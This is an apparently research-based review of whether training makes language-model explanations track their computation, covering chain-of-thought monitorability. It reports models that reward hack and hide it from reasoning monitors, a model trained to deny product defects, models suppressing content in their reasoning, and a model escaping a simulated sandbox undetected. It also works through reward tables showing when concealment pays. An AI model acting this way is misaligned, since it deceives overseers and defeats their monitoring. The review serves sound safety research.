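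The objection about self-knowledge is harder to answer with more data of the same kind. After training, Chua and colleagues' model followed suggested answers far less often, but it was no better at saying when it had followed one. One reply is that oversight doesn't need self-knowledge if the model behaves correctly. A bank can check that its model ignores applicants' names by changing the names and looking at the decisions, without asking the model. This works when the bank knows what to test, but people usually ask for an explanation when they don't know, and then they depend on the model to name an influence that nobody thought to check.

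Training a model's answer to depend on its written reasoning partly avoids this problem. The reader learns about the model from text it actually used, and the model needs no special insight into itself. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, this even exposed hints that the training had not covered. It doesn't help with influences that shape the reasoning before the model writes it, which include most of the cues that Chua and colleagues studied.

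Guo and colleagues' nonsense science questions suggest a way to test the remaining claim. A researcher could take a model trained to follow its stated principles, teach it a new habit through examples alone, and ask it to describe what it now does. If it reports the habit, it can still describe its own behavior after the training. If it states the principle instead, its earlier explanations matched its behavior because training had changed the behavior to fit them, and its explanations will be wrong wherever its behavior departs from the principle.

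## When the text changes and the behavior does not

Training on principles tries to make a model's behavior match its words, but other training has cleaned up the words without changing the behavior. In the best-known case, published by OpenAI in March 2025, Baker and colleagues trained a coding agent on tasks where it could earn reward by cheating. A second model, called a *monitor*, read the agent's chain of thought, and the agent lost reward whenever the monitor detected signs of cheating. Under enough of this pressure, the agent kept cheating, but its chain of thought no longer revealed it.

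Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, produced a similar result in a small model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on short Python problems to pass the tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its reasoning, and used hidden tests to check which programs worked. The version they studied cheated on 86.3 percent of the problems. The monitor caught 1.4 percent of those cases and wrongly flagged 2.9 percent of the others, so a flag was, if anything, slight evidence that the model had not cheated. Anwar and colleagues picked this version because it cheated often and hid it well, so the result shows how much text and behavior can differ, but not how often they do.

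Under the consistency reward that Cheah and colleagues use, a model gains nothing by leaving out a cue that influenced its answer. But a monitor that penalizes a model based only on its reasoning can't detect whether the cue mattered, so it treats every omission as good behavior.

### When a reward on text conflicts with the task

*Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict* (2026) classifies rewards on reasoning text by how they relate to the reward for the result. The two rewards are aligned if text that scores well goes along with results that score well, and orthogonal if they have little to do with each other. They are in conflict if the behavior that earns the most reward for its result naturally produces text that lowers the text reward. In a conflict, the model must give up some reward unless it can write text that doesn't reflect its behavior, so reasoning should become less useful to a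 monitor in this case.

Some made-up numbers show where a consistency reward fits. Suppose a model passes a coding test 30 percent of the time when it works honestly and every time when it cheats, and a pass is worth 1 point. Its average score depends on what else the developer rewards:

| Reward | Works honestly | Cheats and says so | Cheats and hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the test | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
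| Passing, minus 0.8 for revealing cheating | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Passing, plus 0.5 if text and behavior agree | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Passing, plus 0.5 for agreement, minus 0.8 for revealing cheating | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Passing, plus 0.8 for agreement, minus 0.8 for revealing cheating | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The second row resembles Baker and colleagues' experiment, and the model gets the most reward by hiding its cheating. In the third row, the consistency reward is compatible with the task reward because the model gets the most reward by cheating openly. The model therefore discloses its cheating to the developer but continues to cheat.

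The conflict appears when another part of training penalizes the model for admitting that it cheated. At the penalty used here, the model earns the most reward by hiding its cheating when the bonus for agreement is below 0.7. Above 0.7, it earns the most by working honestly, so its behavior changes instead. No bonus makes open cheating the best choice at this penalty.

All this assumes that the developer can detect hidden cheating, which is often possible with a counterfactual test when the cue is planted. If the scorer checks only whether the text looks consistent, hidden cheating also gets the bonus and has the highest reward in both of the last rows.

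Penalizing long reasoning can conflict with honesty in a way that is easy to overlook, because disclosing an influence takes words. Anwar and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b to reach correct answers with shorter reasoning, then scored the result with two measures from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025). *Legibility* is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and *coverage* is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. On hard science questions, the combined score fell from 3.794 to 3.480 out of 4. The drop is small, but these measures would also miss some failures. For example, when cues led GPT-3.5 to argue coherently for wrong answers, its arguments might have scored well on both. Emmons and colleagues present the scores as a check on a model's default reasoning, to use alongside tests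 of models that try to evade monitoring.

### Penalizing only the output

Baker and colleagues' remedy was to penalize bad outputs and hide the chain of thought from the monitor used in training. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* and found that it did not protect the reasoning in any of their three tasks.

They call the effect *feedback spillover* and describe two causes. The same weights produce the reasoning and the output, so a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may also start to write safe-looking reasoning. The output also depends on the reasoning, so safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking output more likely, and training reinforces that reasoning. Explanation training can change behavior in the same two ways.

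In one task, Qwen3-8B had to solve a puzzle and submit its answer to a Python script. The researchers randomized the answer, so the only reliable way to get it right was to read it from the script that checked it. They then penalized outputs that mentioned the checking script. The model still submitted the right answer nearly every time, but its reasoning mentioned reading the script less often. Another task gave Qwen3-4B questions with random answers and a hint that revealed them. When the researchers penalized outputs that mentioned the hint, the model kept using it but mentioned it much less in its reasoning. Because the answers in both tasks were random, consistently correct answers are clear evidence that the models were still using the script or the hint.

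The remaining task is harder to interpret. Qwen-14B had to factor the derivative of a polynomial, and the researchers penalized outputs containing the fully expanded derivative. The expansion disappeared from the reasoning too. But the prompt included examples of the product rule, which doesn't require the expansion and which the model did not use before training. If the model learned to use the product rule, its behavior changed along with its text.

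Drori and colleagues tried two fixes. One uses separate models to write the reasoning and the output. The other removes the part of the update that reinforces reasoning for leading to a safe-looking output, much as Pres and colleagues drop a term to protect behavior. Together, the fixes eliminated the spillover in the script task and most of it in the polynomial task without reducing reward. In the hint task they preserved the mentions, but the training reward fell almost to zero. Drori and colleagues advise developers not to assume that output-only penalties leave the reasoning intact, and add that their results don't contradict earlier evidence that models keep their reasoning visible when they need it to complete the task.

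*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that rewarding results on problems with checkable answers sometimes makes reasoning easier to monitor, depending on the training data. The gains were associated with less varied outputs and more attention to the prompt, but not with answers that depended more on the reasoning. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more predictable behavior.

### Reward models that punish admissions

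Developers usually train chat models on preferences, using a *reward model* to score responses in place of the people whose preferences they want to satisfy. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) point out in *Truthful or Fabricated?* that the reward model receives only the text, so it can't detect whether the explanation matches what produced the answer.

The researchers built two tests in which an honest explanation could reveal that the model had broken an instruction. In the first, Llama-3.1-8B solved math problems with a "math book" in its prompt. The book contained the solution, but the prompt told the model not to use it. In the second, the model chose "his" or "her" to complete a sentence about someone identified by profession, such as a toolmaker, and the prompt told it not to rely on stereotypes. To measure how much the model relied on the forbidden information, the researchers replaced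 the solution with one to an unrelated problem in the first test, and the profession with a neutral word such as "person" in the second.

The model relied on the solution even before preference training. Giving it the solution raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage points but raised the share of responses acknowledging that it used the solution by only 1.6 points. The gap widened when the researchers sampled 16 responses to each problem and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Accuracy rose from 75.2 to 93.6 percent, while the share of responses with an acknowledgment fell from 2.7 to 1.7 percent. This step involved no training, so the changes reflect the reward model's higher scores for correct answers that don't mention the solution.

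Ferreira and colleagues then trained the model on these preferences. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the correct or stereotyped answer only when the forbidden information was present and didn't admit using it. To help the reward model, they ran each prompt again without the information. If the model no longer gave the correct or stereotyped answer, they added a *causal attribution* (a statement of what influenced the answer) to the original response, acknowledging that the model had used the information. The reward model scored this longer version.

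| Training | Unfaithful, math | Unfaithful, pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 13.7% |
| 27-billion-parameter reward model | 27.2% | 20.8% |
| The same, with causal attribution | 23.6% | 12.3% |
| 8-billion-parameter reward model | 25.7% | 13.2% |
| The same, with causal attribution | 22.8% | 7.4% |

Ordinary preference training clearly made the pronoun explanations less faithful with the larger reward model, but not with the smaller one. On math, unfaithfulness rose by a few points at most in this test, though it rose more when the researchers took a majority vote over 16 samples. Attribution helped in 14 of 16 comparisons, and it helped much more on pronouns than on math.

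Attribution also changed the answers. The researchers added the sentence whether or not the model had already admitted using the information, so an admission earned no advantage. A response scored well if the model reached a good answer without the forbidden information. Preference training with attribution left the model about 7 or 8 points less reliant on professions than ordinary preference training did, but at most 2.4 points less reliant on the math solutions. Admissions usually rose as well. The lower rate of unfaithful explanations therefore reflects both better disclosure and less use of the forbidden information, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

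### Preparing a model to disclose

Another approach is to train a model to state in its reasoning what influenced its answer, before it learns to reward hack. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call their version *verbalization fine-tuning*. They found cases where a cue had changed an answer from Llama-3.1-8B without appearing as a reason in its chain of thought. They then had Claude Sonnet 4 edit the reasoning Llama had written when the cue was absent, so that it followed the cue and acknowledged doing so. They trained Llama on these edited examples, which covered only two kinds of cue.

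Turpin and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning with a deliberately flawed reward to three versions of the model: the original, one prepared with verbalization fine-tuning, and one prepared with Chua and colleagues' consistency training, which teaches a model to ignore cues. On 90 percent of the questions, a cue pointed to a wrong answer and the model earned reward for choosing it. The results below are averages over the five kinds of cue that neither preparation had included.

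| Preparation | Follows the cue | Discloses it when it does | Follows it without disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | over 99% | 11% | 88% |
| Training to ignore cues | over 99% | 1% | 99% |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | over 99% | 94% | 6% |

Preparation made no lasting difference to the behavior, since all three models learned to follow the cue almost every time. Turpin and colleagues attribute the difference in disclosure to whether the preparation was compatible with the later reward. A model can admit to following cues and still earn the reward for following them, but it loses that reward if it ignores them, so reinforcement learning undid the training to ignore cues. Testing only before reinforcement learning would have favored the method that later failed most completely, since 2.5 percent of responses followed a cue without disclosure after training to ignore cues, compared with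 6 percent after verbalization fine-tuning.

The disclosure rate rose from 43 to 94 percent during reinforcement learning, although nothing rewarded disclosure. This is probably because reasoning that cited the cue usually went on to follow it, so the reward reinforced both. The unprepared model cited cues in only 8 percent of the cases they influenced, so the reward had few citations to reinforce.

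This also limits what the 94 percent shows, because by the end the cue influenced nearly every answer, and a model that always cited it would be right nearly every time. Turpin and colleagues checked this with *balanced accuracy*, which averages how often the model cites a cue that mattered and how often it leaves out one that didn't. Guessing scores 50 percent. The prepared model scored 68 percent before reinforcement learning and 77 percent at its best, then fell to 57 percent as it began citing the cue almost every time. The admissions also became less informative. Early ones often named the answer the model would otherwise have given, while later ones were often remarks such as "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C."

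A fairer test also excluded three kinds of cue from the flawed reward, but the models still learned to follow those cues about 70 percent of the time. The prepared model followed them without disclosure in 15 percent of responses, compared with 63 percent for the unprepared model. Turpin and colleagues warn that on harder tasks, where a model must work out a cheat in writing, training it to discuss cheating might make its behavior worse by leading it to find exploits it would otherwise have missed.

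*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) uses GEPA, a method that improves a model's written instructions instead of retraining the model. When the resulting instructions led to frequent cheating, they often described the cheat in detail, so a developer could read the strategy in the prompt. Models trained with reinforcement learning also learned to cheat, but they mentioned it less consistently and usually in passing.

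### Rewarding the report separately

In December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced *confessions*, in which a model gives its answer and then, when asked, writes a separate report on whether it did what it was supposed to do. Training rewards the report for honesty, and the report doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can confess without losing the reward it got by cheating.

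In the made-up coding example, this removes the penalty for revealing cheating and applies the agreement bonus only to the report. A model that cheats scores at least as well if it reports the cheating honestly as if it denies it, and its incentive to cheat doesn't change. The design therefore gives the model no direct reason to improve its answers or to make them easier to report. Training on reports could still change the answers as a side effect, as training on explanations did in Guo and colleagues' experiments. Somebody also has to judge whether a report is honest, and a judge who can't detect a hidden shortcut will reward a report that leaves it out.

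Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, train a model to make occasional factual mistakes and to admit them when asked. Because they create the misconduct themselves, they know the honest answer in advance and don't have to judge what it is. The training does change the model's behavior, since it now makes mistakes on purpose, but the purpose of that change is to give it something to admit.

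### Revealing a strategy or replacing it

Anwar and colleagues tried to reverse the damage in their cheating model without showing its reasoning to a monitor. Their reward measures how much the reasoning reveals about the output. For each prompt, the model writes several pairs of reasoning and output. The reward for a pair is

reward = (1 / output length) × [ log P(output | its own reasoning) − log (average P(output | each sampled reasoning)) ]

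Suppose there are four samples, and an output has a probability of 80 percent after its own reasoning and 10 percent after each of the other three. The average is 27.5 percent, so the difference in logs is 1.07. If the output is equally likely after all four, its reasoning provides no information about the output, and the reward is zero.

This estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output, which equals

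H(output | prompt) − H(output | prompt, reasoning)

A model that always gives the same output gets no reward, because its output has no entropy for the reasoning to explain. The constant coin and the "be safe" rule can satisfy a consistency reward, but they would fail here for this reason. But under this reward, a model that alternates between two answers and states each one in its reasoning scores higher than one that always gives the better answer.

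Anwar and colleagues limit how far the output may move from the original model's output *given the same reasoning*. This discourages the model from inventing a private meaning for its words. The limit doesn't control which reasoning the model writes, so behavior can still change. Anwar and colleagues name two ways the score can rise. In *revelation*, the reasoning exposes a strategy that the model still follows. In *replacement*, the model switches strategies, and both its reasoning and its behavior change.

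They tested the method on the cheating coder and on a customer-support version of gpt-oss-120b. The second model had learned from synthetic documents to deny product defects and to keep its reasoning from showing it. Their published rates give the following counts per 1,000 responses:

| | Cheats or denials | Caught from the reasoning | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, before | 863 | 12 | 851 |
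| Coding, after | 266 | 99 | 167 |
| Customer support, before | 556 | 220 | 336 |
| Customer support, after | 245 | 228 | 17 |

Both models misbehaved much less after training, though the reward does not mention cheating or defects. In the coding task, correct solutions rose from 11.2 to 48.6 percent. To find out why, Anwar and colleagues had the original and trained versions of the model write code from each other's reasoning. The original model already wrote correct code when given the trained model's reasoning, so most of the gain was replacement that happened through the text.

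The evidence for revelation is mixed. In coding, the monitor caught 99 cheats per 1,000 programs, up from 12, so some of the cheating became visible. A reward for longer reasoning did not have this effect. In customer support, the monitor caught 93 percent of the remaining denials, up from 40 percent, which Anwar and colleagues consider consistent with revelation. But the number of denials caught hardly changed. If training replaced the hidden denials with honest answers and left the visible ones alone, the detection rate would also rise, without any denial becoming easier to spot.

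SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, provides a better example of text changing alone. A different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, gave unsafe answers 21.9 percent of the time before training and 22.8 percent after. A monitor reading part of the reasoning became better at predicting which answers would be unsafe, with balanced accuracy rising from 64.5 to 69.8 percent. In tests that cut the reasoning short, it did not influence the answers any more than before. Instead, Anwar and colleagues found that the model less often wrote a plan to comply with a harmful request and then failed to carry it out in its answer.

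### Reasoning text in deployed models

These experiments used models trained for the purpose. Developers of commercial models mostly try to keep reward signals away from reasoning text, but they haven't always succeeded.

In 2026, OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that graders had seen the chain of thought in some training runs for released models. The affected models were GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but said it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The company kept its policy against grading reasoning.

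The safety research group Redwood Research saw an early draft and mostly agreed. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of the training samples for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI had two main kinds of evidence. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and the monitorability score from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a set of tests by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, stayed fairly constant during the affected stages. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the monitorability score, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

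Redwood's reviewer wrote that this removed about 80 percent of the concern the news had raised. The remaining concern is about rare disclosures. If a model admitted to a dangerous goal in 0.1 percent of the graded samples and lost reward each time, that would be about 15 of every million samples overall (the review's own figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error). In a very large training run, this might still be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning the goal, and a general monitorability score would probably not show the change. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed such admissions at perhaps 3 percent.

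Anthropic's errors affected a larger share of training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* draws on the company's system cards and risk reports. About 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview exposed the model's reasoning to the reward, and the same fault affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The Opus 4.6 system card reports a separate error that affected fewer than 0.01 percent of samples, mostly near the end of training. The article praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding such mistakes, but OpenAI later disclosed that it had made them too.

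Redwood suggests that reading 100 random reward inputs would probably have exposed the larger fault. If 8 percent of inputs contain reasoning, the chance of finding at least one in 100 is more than 99.9 percent. For a fault affecting 0.01 percent of inputs, the chance is about 1 percent. Redwood also suggests changing the reasoning in a sample, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the reward changes. A developer can run this counterfactual test of the reward function automatically on many samples.

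Nobody has shown that either company's accident made its models' reasoning less honest. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but he attributes this mainly to ordinary training on outputs. In his view, Claude's thinking isn't sharply separated from its answers, so training on the answers also affects the thinking. This would be the kind of spillover Drori and colleagues describe, and it would continue even if both companies stopped grading reasoning.

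The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release and tracks how easy they are to monitor. Its technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many properties that monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

One of these properties is that models have trouble controlling what they write while they reason. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that several frontier models were poor at this and got worse the longer they reasoned. By December, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI had found that recent models could leave specified content out of their reasoning more reliably than earlier ones, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had told the models to leave the content out, and it gave no figures on how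 often they do so unprompted.

Monitoring only actions is an imperfect substitute. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs.

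AISI also measured how hard a math problem models can solve without writing out any working. Earlier models managed problems that would take a strong competition student up to about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra managed problems that would take about 40 minutes. Drori and colleagues' point that models keep their reasoning visible when a task requires it therefore applies to fewer tasks than it did a year ago. On tasks that models can now solve without written reasoning, a reward that shapes the text can change it with little effect on performance, so the behavior is less likely to change.

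## Whether higher scores show that explanations track computation

A model that can solve a problem without writing out its working can also explain its answer without describing how it got there. Such an explanation will still score well if it happens to fit the model's other answers. A higher score shows that explanations and behavior agree more often, but a developer has to rule out other reasons they might agree before concluding that the explanations now track the model's computation.

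### Tests that compare outputs with outputs

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that existing faithfulness tests can't show that a model's explanations track its computation. The tests check whether the model's outputs on specially designed inputs fit together, without comparing the explanation with anything inside the model. They call this self-consistency and consider it necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model might use different parameters to produce its answers and its explanations and still keep them consistent. Similarly, a press officer who has studied a minister's past decisions can give reasons that fit all of them without knowing how the minister decides.

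If the tests measured one property, they would roughly agree about the same model. Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight existing tests on 11 open models, using 100 examples from each of five tasks. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the share of LLaMA 2-7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1 to 65 percent, depending on the test. GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, scored either 0 or 100 percent on each of the five tests of its chain of thought.

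GPT-2 got these extreme scores because it ignores the edits. An unchanged answer counts as faithful when the edit adds a user's suggested answer, but as unfaithful when the edit puts a mistake into the model's reasoning. So GPT-2 gets full marks for the first kind of edit and none for the second, although it does the same thing both times.

The disagreement among tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because some tests examine reasoning before the answer while others examine explanations after it, and the results of the existing tests varied considerably between runs. The disagreement still means that a developer who sees a gain on one test can't assume another test would show it.

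Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, gets somewhat closer to the model's workings. It hides parts of the input to estimate how much each word contributes to the answer and to the explanation. The score is the cosine similarity between the two lists of contributions. If three words contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the answer but 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to the explanation, the score is 0.46, compared with 1 for identical lists. GPT-2's chain of thought, which had passed the suggestion test every time, scored 0.00 on the same task.

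Parcalabescu and Frank say that CC-SHAP still measures only consistency. The same words can contribute to an answer and an explanation for different reasons. This also limits what Guo and colleagues' activation patching can show.

### Written steps and parallel computation

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues argue that chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought present it as a way to interpret a model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

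Their main argument is that a language model processes information in many components at once and often has several routes to the same answer, while text presents one step after another. The text can therefore follow at most one route and may leave out others that mattered. In one example they cite, researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's working for the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12.

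A counterfactual test can miss a mismatch between a model's explanation and its computation. Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that it combines a memorized estimate for numbers of about that size with other features that calculate the sum. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the standard method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

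Suppose a tester changes 59 to 58. A reader who believes the explanation will predict 94, and the model will presumably answer 94. The explanation passes, as it will on every sum where both methods give the same result. A test that measures the gain over the no-explanation baseline would give the explanation no credit, because anyone can guess that the model adds small numbers correctly. But that test wouldn't reveal that the explanation is wrong either.

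Barez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence about parallel computation comes from smaller models. They don't require an explanation to match the computation step by step, and they accept that an incomplete one can be informative. They want evidence that the written steps affect the answer. A developer could get this evidence by altering the steps, by training a second model to recognize steps that mattered, or by intervening on the model's activations. Even then, they say, the text may omit other causes of the answer.

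They are cautious about training as a remedy. They cite Tanneru and colleagues, who tried to penalize inconsistent explanations and only partly succeeded. On complex problems, the models often went back to giving plausible explanations that had not caused their answers.

### Is prediction enough?

One reply is that most users don't need to know about the computation. If a hospital wants to know how a model will assess its next patient, an explanation that accurately predicts the assessment is useful, however the model produced that explanation.

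Mayne and colleagues found that explanations help predict a model's answers to related cases. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, covering subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most datasets, the two cases were real records that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. Five simulators predicted a model's answer to one case from its answer to the other, with and without the explanation of that answer. Explanations raised the simulators' average accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The table shows five of the models, all since replaced by newer ones.

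| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | All five simulators wrong with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

To test whether the explanations contained self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each one with an explanation from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced a higher normalized gain in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 percent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 percent with those from other families.

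An outsider's explanation therefore provided between 88 and 95 percent of the benefit. Most of what the simulators learned must have been about the task, or about how language models in general approach it. The simulators also expected answers to change too often, and explanations reduced this bias. When the answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B predicted a change in 38.8 percent of cases without explanations and 20.4 percent with them.

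The last few points are the best evidence in the study that models have self-knowledge. In their summary of the work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest that models may be able to observe their own reasoning, or may just have learned facts about themselves during training. Only the first would connect an explanation to the computation behind a particular answer.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* reports a similar pattern for chain of thought on questions about short passages. Llama's reasoning raised a simulator's exact-match score by 24.0 points when the simulator was predicting Llama, and by an average of 18.2 points when it was predicting other models. Explanations written after the answer added only 3 to 4 points. In Qwen models, however, Mayne and colleagues found that the explanation shown to users helped more than the reasoning. The difference may come from the tasks. Reasoning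 about a passage can contain facts that help with the next question about it, while a long chain of thought about a patient may make the few features that mattered hard to find.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations helped both people and language models predict a model's answers to general-knowledge questions. The gain was about 30 percentage points for the weaker of two model judges and about 15 for the stronger one. It also depended on how the researchers had changed the questions. A developer could therefore report quite different gains for the same explanations by choosing a different judge or set of questions.

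An average gain can also hide serious failures. In one of Mayne and colleagues' dilemmas, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, killing the men. Anyone relying on the stated principle would have predicted the wrong choice and would not have suspected that gender mattered.

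The last column of the table counts cases where all five simulators were wrong after reading the explanation. Some simulators might have been wrong without it, so the column probably overstates how often explanations mislead. But the moral dilemmas as a group had an average normalized gain of only 6.0 percent, compared with 42.8 percent for diabetes, and Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions about the dilemmas clearly worse. Mayne and colleagues also studied ordinary questions on which models had no obvious incentive to misreport, whereas training with a consistency reward gives a model an incentive to write whatever explanations score well.

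### Cue tests on newer models

Mayne and colleagues looked for a new measure because the usual one, the cue test, had stopped working on the newest models. The test checks whether a model discloses a cue's influence on its answer, so it only works if the cue influences the model. They report that Claude Opus 4 reliably ignored the standard cues and that Anthropic dropped the measure for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic wrote in that model's system card that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Mayne and colleagues call the test's failure on newer models the *vanishing signal problem*.

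If a cue changes 350 of a model's 1,000 answers, a tester can estimate fairly well how often the model discloses the cue's influence. If the cue changes only five, one extra admission raises the disclosure rate by 20 percentage points. If it changes none, there is no rate to measure, so the test can't show whether the model has become more or less candid.

Training a model to ignore cues has the same effect. It raises the consistency score and removes the cases a developer would need in order to check whether disclosure had improved.

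Claude 4.1 Opus, a later model than Claude Opus 4, still followed wrong hints on 80 percent of the medical questions in Afolabi and colleagues' experiment. How much a cue test can reveal therefore depends on the cue and the subject as well as the model, so a developer should report how many answers the cue changed alongside any disclosure rate.

### Explanations that give away the answer

Prediction scores can be misleading when the explanation restates the answer that the simulator has to predict, because the simulator can copy the answer from the explanation. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call this *leakage*. In one of their examples, a question asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and "exhaustion" is one of three options. The explanation reads, "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted,"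 so a simulator could choose the right option without seeing the question.

That is also how Hase and colleagues detect leakage. They show the simulator only the explanation, and if it predicts the answer correctly, they count the explanation as leaking. They then calculate the gain in accuracy from adding the explanation to the question, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and average the two:

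adjusted score = ½ × (gain from leaking explanations + gain from non-leaking explanations)

The adjustment can greatly change the result. For one model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator was right 99.97 percent of the time with the explanations, but the adjusted score was only 4.34 points. For another, the figures were 93.72 percent and −15.83 points, because the explanations that didn't leak tended to mislead the simulator.

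Leakage isn't a fault in itself, since human explanations leaked about 85 percent of the time on commonsense questions and 97 percent on the sentence task by the same measure. But a reward for raw accuracy can rise whether a model gives better reasons or only restates its answer more clearly.

Hase and colleagues also tried an early form of explanation training that penalizes leakage:

reward = α × P(answer | question, explanation) − (1 − α) × P(answer | explanation)

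The weight α balances the two parts. The model earned this reward only for its explanations, not for changing its answers to suit the simulator. The results were modest, and with the more stable of two training methods, only one of four changes in the adjusted score was statistically significant.

Counterfactual tests reduce leakage by requiring predictions about a different input, but they don't eliminate it. In Hase and Potts's cue experiments, the trained model's reasoning supports the answer that the simulator has to predict, so the simulator can copy that answer without working out how the cue influenced it.

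### Explaining behavior that nobody planted

Both planted cues and tables of patient data limit what researchers can find, because someone has decided in advance what might matter. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues avoid this in *Would this change your answer?*, which introduces a system called CHIVE. It looks for odd behavior in a model's ordinary responses and then runs experiments to find the cause:

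1. The target model answers thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behavior. It also writes a yes-or-no question for measuring how often the behavior occurs.
3. The investigator edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures the rate again. It runs between 5 and 15 such experiments for each behavior.
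4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. Gemma had relied on the parameter names instead of the arithmetic.

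CHIVE can also find unfaithful reasoning without a planted cue. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. But the show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. Cases like this could partly replace cue tests, which are no longer useful for newer models, but developers have to search for them.

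### Reading activations did not improve prediction

If output tests can't reveal a model's computation, an obvious next step is to look inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor model a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change a behavior substantially. They counted an edit as effective if it changed the behavior's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and ineffective if it changed the rate by 15 or less.

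Some predictors could also use one of three tools. An *activation oracle* is a model that answers questions about another model's activations. A *natural-language autoencoder* describes an activation in words. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks an activation into labeled features. The scores below, for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B, are the probability that a predictor rates a randomly chosen effective edit as more likely to matter than a randomly chosen ineffective one. Guessing scores 0.5.

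| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

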